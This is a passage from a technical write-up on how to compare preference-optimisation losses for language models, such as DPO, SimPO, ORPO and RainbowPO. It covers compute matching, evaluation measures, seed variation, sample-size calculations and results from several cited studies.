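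Two losses can use different amounts of compute on the same data. In the running example, SFT on A processes 50 response tokens, while ranking all four candidates processes 170. Comparing the losses on the same prompts shows which gives better results from the same data. A second SFT run with 3.4 times as many steps shows whether adding the rank term is better than training for longer.

Training length can change the result too. In Zhao and colleagues' RainbowPO experiments, SimPO led DPO by 10.0 points after one pass over the data (48.0% against 38.0%). After three passes and further tuning, it led by 4.8 points.

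The starting model matters most when testing the supervised term. If earlier SFT already used the same preferred responses, the term repeats that training and may look useless, even though a model without that SFT would need it. The test should start from the model the developer plans to use. Repeating the test from a model without that SFT would show whether the result depends on the earlier training.

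### What to measure

The main measures should be a second reward model, unused in training, and accuracy on tasks that have verifiable answers.

Accuracy can partly measure formatting. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K. Before further training, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 62.9% of problems under flexible marking but only 10.7% under strict marking, which requires a set answer format. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO beat SFT by 9.4 points under strict marking, but Li's figures for the effect of formatting imply a lead of only about 0.6 points under flexible marking. Reporting both scores separates improvements in reasoning from improvements in formatting.

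Testing on more than one task is also necessary. Five methods for training 1.5-billion-parameter models on GSM8K problems produced scores that spanned 19.3 points on the GSM8K test but only 0.54 points on the harder MATH test.

For open-ended answers, a length-controlled win rate reduces the advantage of longer answers, but the models used as judges are still imperfect. Zhao and colleagues cite figures in which AlpacaEval 2's GPT-4 Turbo judge agrees with human choices 68.5% of the time and Llama-3-70B agrees 67.5% of the time. A result that appears under only one of two judges needs human evaluation.

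Training with several seeds shows how much results vary by chance. Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model with DPO using two seeds and got 16.45% and 12.43%. In earlier runs, a software fault kept the seed from reaching the component that orders the training data, so runs with different seeds produced identical models. Comparing the final losses of two such runs is a quick way to catch this.

### How many comparisons

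Suppose one version truly wins 53% of head-to-head comparisons against another. The usual standard is a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The required number of comparisons is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.53 \times 0.47}}{0.53 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}180.$$

Each pair of answers should come from a different prompt, since repeated answers to one prompt are not independent. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would give only about a 40% chance of detecting the difference. If the study tests five such differences and divides the 5% false-positive risk among them, the number of prompts needed rises to about 3,240.

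Interactions are harder to detect because they compare one difference with another. This involves four versions instead of two, so the same precision requires twice as many results per version. Only more seeds, not extra prompts, can reduce the uncertainty from variation between training runs.

### Parts that interact in RainbowPO

Zhao and colleagues came closer to a factorial design than most researchers. They added parts to both DPO and length-normalised DPO, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses. The table shows the percentage-point change in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as judge.

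| Added part | On DPO | On length-normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of reference model and fixed margin | −1.70 | +3.18 |
| Pair weights based on the reference model's uncertainty | −0.74 | +1.65 |
| Sampling that favours high-reward responses | +0.99 | −1.05 |
| Margin | −0.18 | −1.50 |
| Supervised term | – | −4.37 |

The effects of three parts change sign, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the parts are not independent in practice. The mixture's swing of 4.9 points is about three times its standard error. But with Llama-3-70B as judge, the mixture gained 2.9 points on DPO and 0.5 on the length-normalised version, which reverses the pattern. Only the sampling method's effect changes sign under both judges, and its swing is small enough to be due to chance. The warning that parts can interact is reasonable, but these figures do not establish which ones do.

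The supervised term lowered the win rate by 4.4 points under GPT-4 and 1.0 under Llama. The study doesn't give the term's effect on DPO without length normalisation, so we can't tell whether the term and length normalisation interact. The parts were also tuned one at a time, with earlier choices held fixed, much like the developer's search in the invented example.

### A separate SFT stage or a supervised term

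Gorbatovski and colleagues compared supervised training inside the preference loss with supervised training in a separate stage before it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in every case, so the separate stage added no new data. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | ORPO (%) | ASFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference loss with supervised term, no SFT stage | 14.8 | 14.5 |
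| SFT stage, then preference loss alone | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| SFT stage, then preference loss with supervised term | 13.4 | 11.4 |

SFT alone scored 6.7%, and SFT followed by DPO scored 23.4%. Moving the supervised training into its own stage therefore raised ORPO's score to DPO's level. Keeping the supervised term after that stage removed the benefit. The gain for ASFT is less than twice its standard error, though ASFT also improved on Arena-Hard.

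The test leaves out light supervised terms. In the runs without an SFT stage, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 1 on the preference loss, and 1 worked best. Since 1 was the largest weight they tried, a larger one, which would make the supervised term relatively weaker, might have done better. In the running example, a weight of 1 makes ORPO's supervised push on A, averaged over tokens, slightly stronger than its preference push.

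ASFT also shows why a version with the supervised term "off" needs checking. Its preference loss is

$$-\log P(y_w) - \log\big(1 - P(y_l)\big),$$

where $P$ is the typical token probability used in ORPO. The left-hand part is already the token-averaged supervised loss, 1.2 for A. With a preference weight of 1, deleting the separate supervised term only halves the total weight on imitation. RRHF's rank term contains no such hidden copy, so the finding may not carry over to it.

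The separate SFT stage can be short. In another experiment, SFT on 21,000 examples, about 10% of the UltraChat dataset, gave at least 95% of the final win rate achieved with the full dataset.

### Eight losses with similar tuning

For their main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues gave every loss a separate SFT stage and searched over $\beta$ and, in most cases, several learning rates. They ran ORPO and ASFT without their supervised terms. Pairwise losses depend on the gap between two scores, as RRHF's rank term does. Pointwise losses compare each score with a fixed target, raising the preferred response's score and lowering the rejected one's. The table gives each loss's best results for wins against reference summaries, length-controlled wins on AlpacaEval 2, and average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

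| Loss | Type | Summaries, Llama 3B | Instructions, Llama 3B | Instructions, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
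| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

The four pairwise losses are within 1.5 points of each other on instructions at 8 billion parameters, with standard errors of about 0.8, so the table does not show that any one of them is best. The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses averages 5.1 points in that column and remains when each loss is represented by the average of its three best settings. Mistral 7B shows the same division. The gap is small or absent on summaries and with the smaller model on instructions.

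Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use capacity to raise or lower all of a prompt's scores together, which does not improve the ranking. Pairwise losses do not directly encourage such shifts. A supervised term also affects the level of a score, so it might have a similar drawback, but they did not test this explanation on supervised terms.

### Twenty variants at fixed settings

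Li's comparison has more losses and seeds but less tuning. It covers DPO and 19 alternatives, each with five runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. No alternative scored significantly higher than DPO's 49.8% on GSM8K after correction for multiple comparisons. A hinge version of DPO scored 49.9%, which agrees with other evidence that the choice between hinge and logistic losses matters little.

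Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains, but the test could easily miss useful ones. With five runs per loss and DPO's standard deviation of 2.3 points, a true gain must be at least 5.5 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. ORPO beat DPO by 4.1 points, and DPOP beat it by 3.9. Both have a term that protects the preferred response's probability, so such a term may still help in mathematics. For 12 of the 20 loss functions, the final training loss was also identical across all five seeds, which makes their reported spread hard to interpret.

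SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO, the only significant difference. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, which sets a margin of 5 on the average log-probability. To meet that margin, a typical token of the preferred response would have to be about 150 times as probable as one of the rejected response. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a margin of 0.5 for SimPO on instructions, following its developers' recommendation. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about how a well-tuned SimPO would perform.

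At 7 billion parameters, however, SimPO scored highest of the five methods with the same settings under strict marking, at 85.8% against DPO's 83.9% and SFT's 76.4%. Li attributes the reversal to model size. Li trained the larger models with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights, so Li also tried LoRA on the 3-billion-parameter model and found little effect. But the experiment doesn't include full training at 7 billion parameters, so it can't rule out an effect of LoRA that appears only in larger models. Developers should therefore test the terms at the model size and with the training method they intend to use.

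A smaller comparison in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026), on writing product reviews, also found no consistent advantage over DPO for IPO, CPO, KTO or ORPO. RainbowPO is the main exception. Using the model's own responses, tuned SimPO kept its 4.8-point lead over DPO, and the full RainbowPO method led by 8.0 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a fixed dataset of responses from other models, and this difference in source may explain why SimPO's advantage disappeared in their study.
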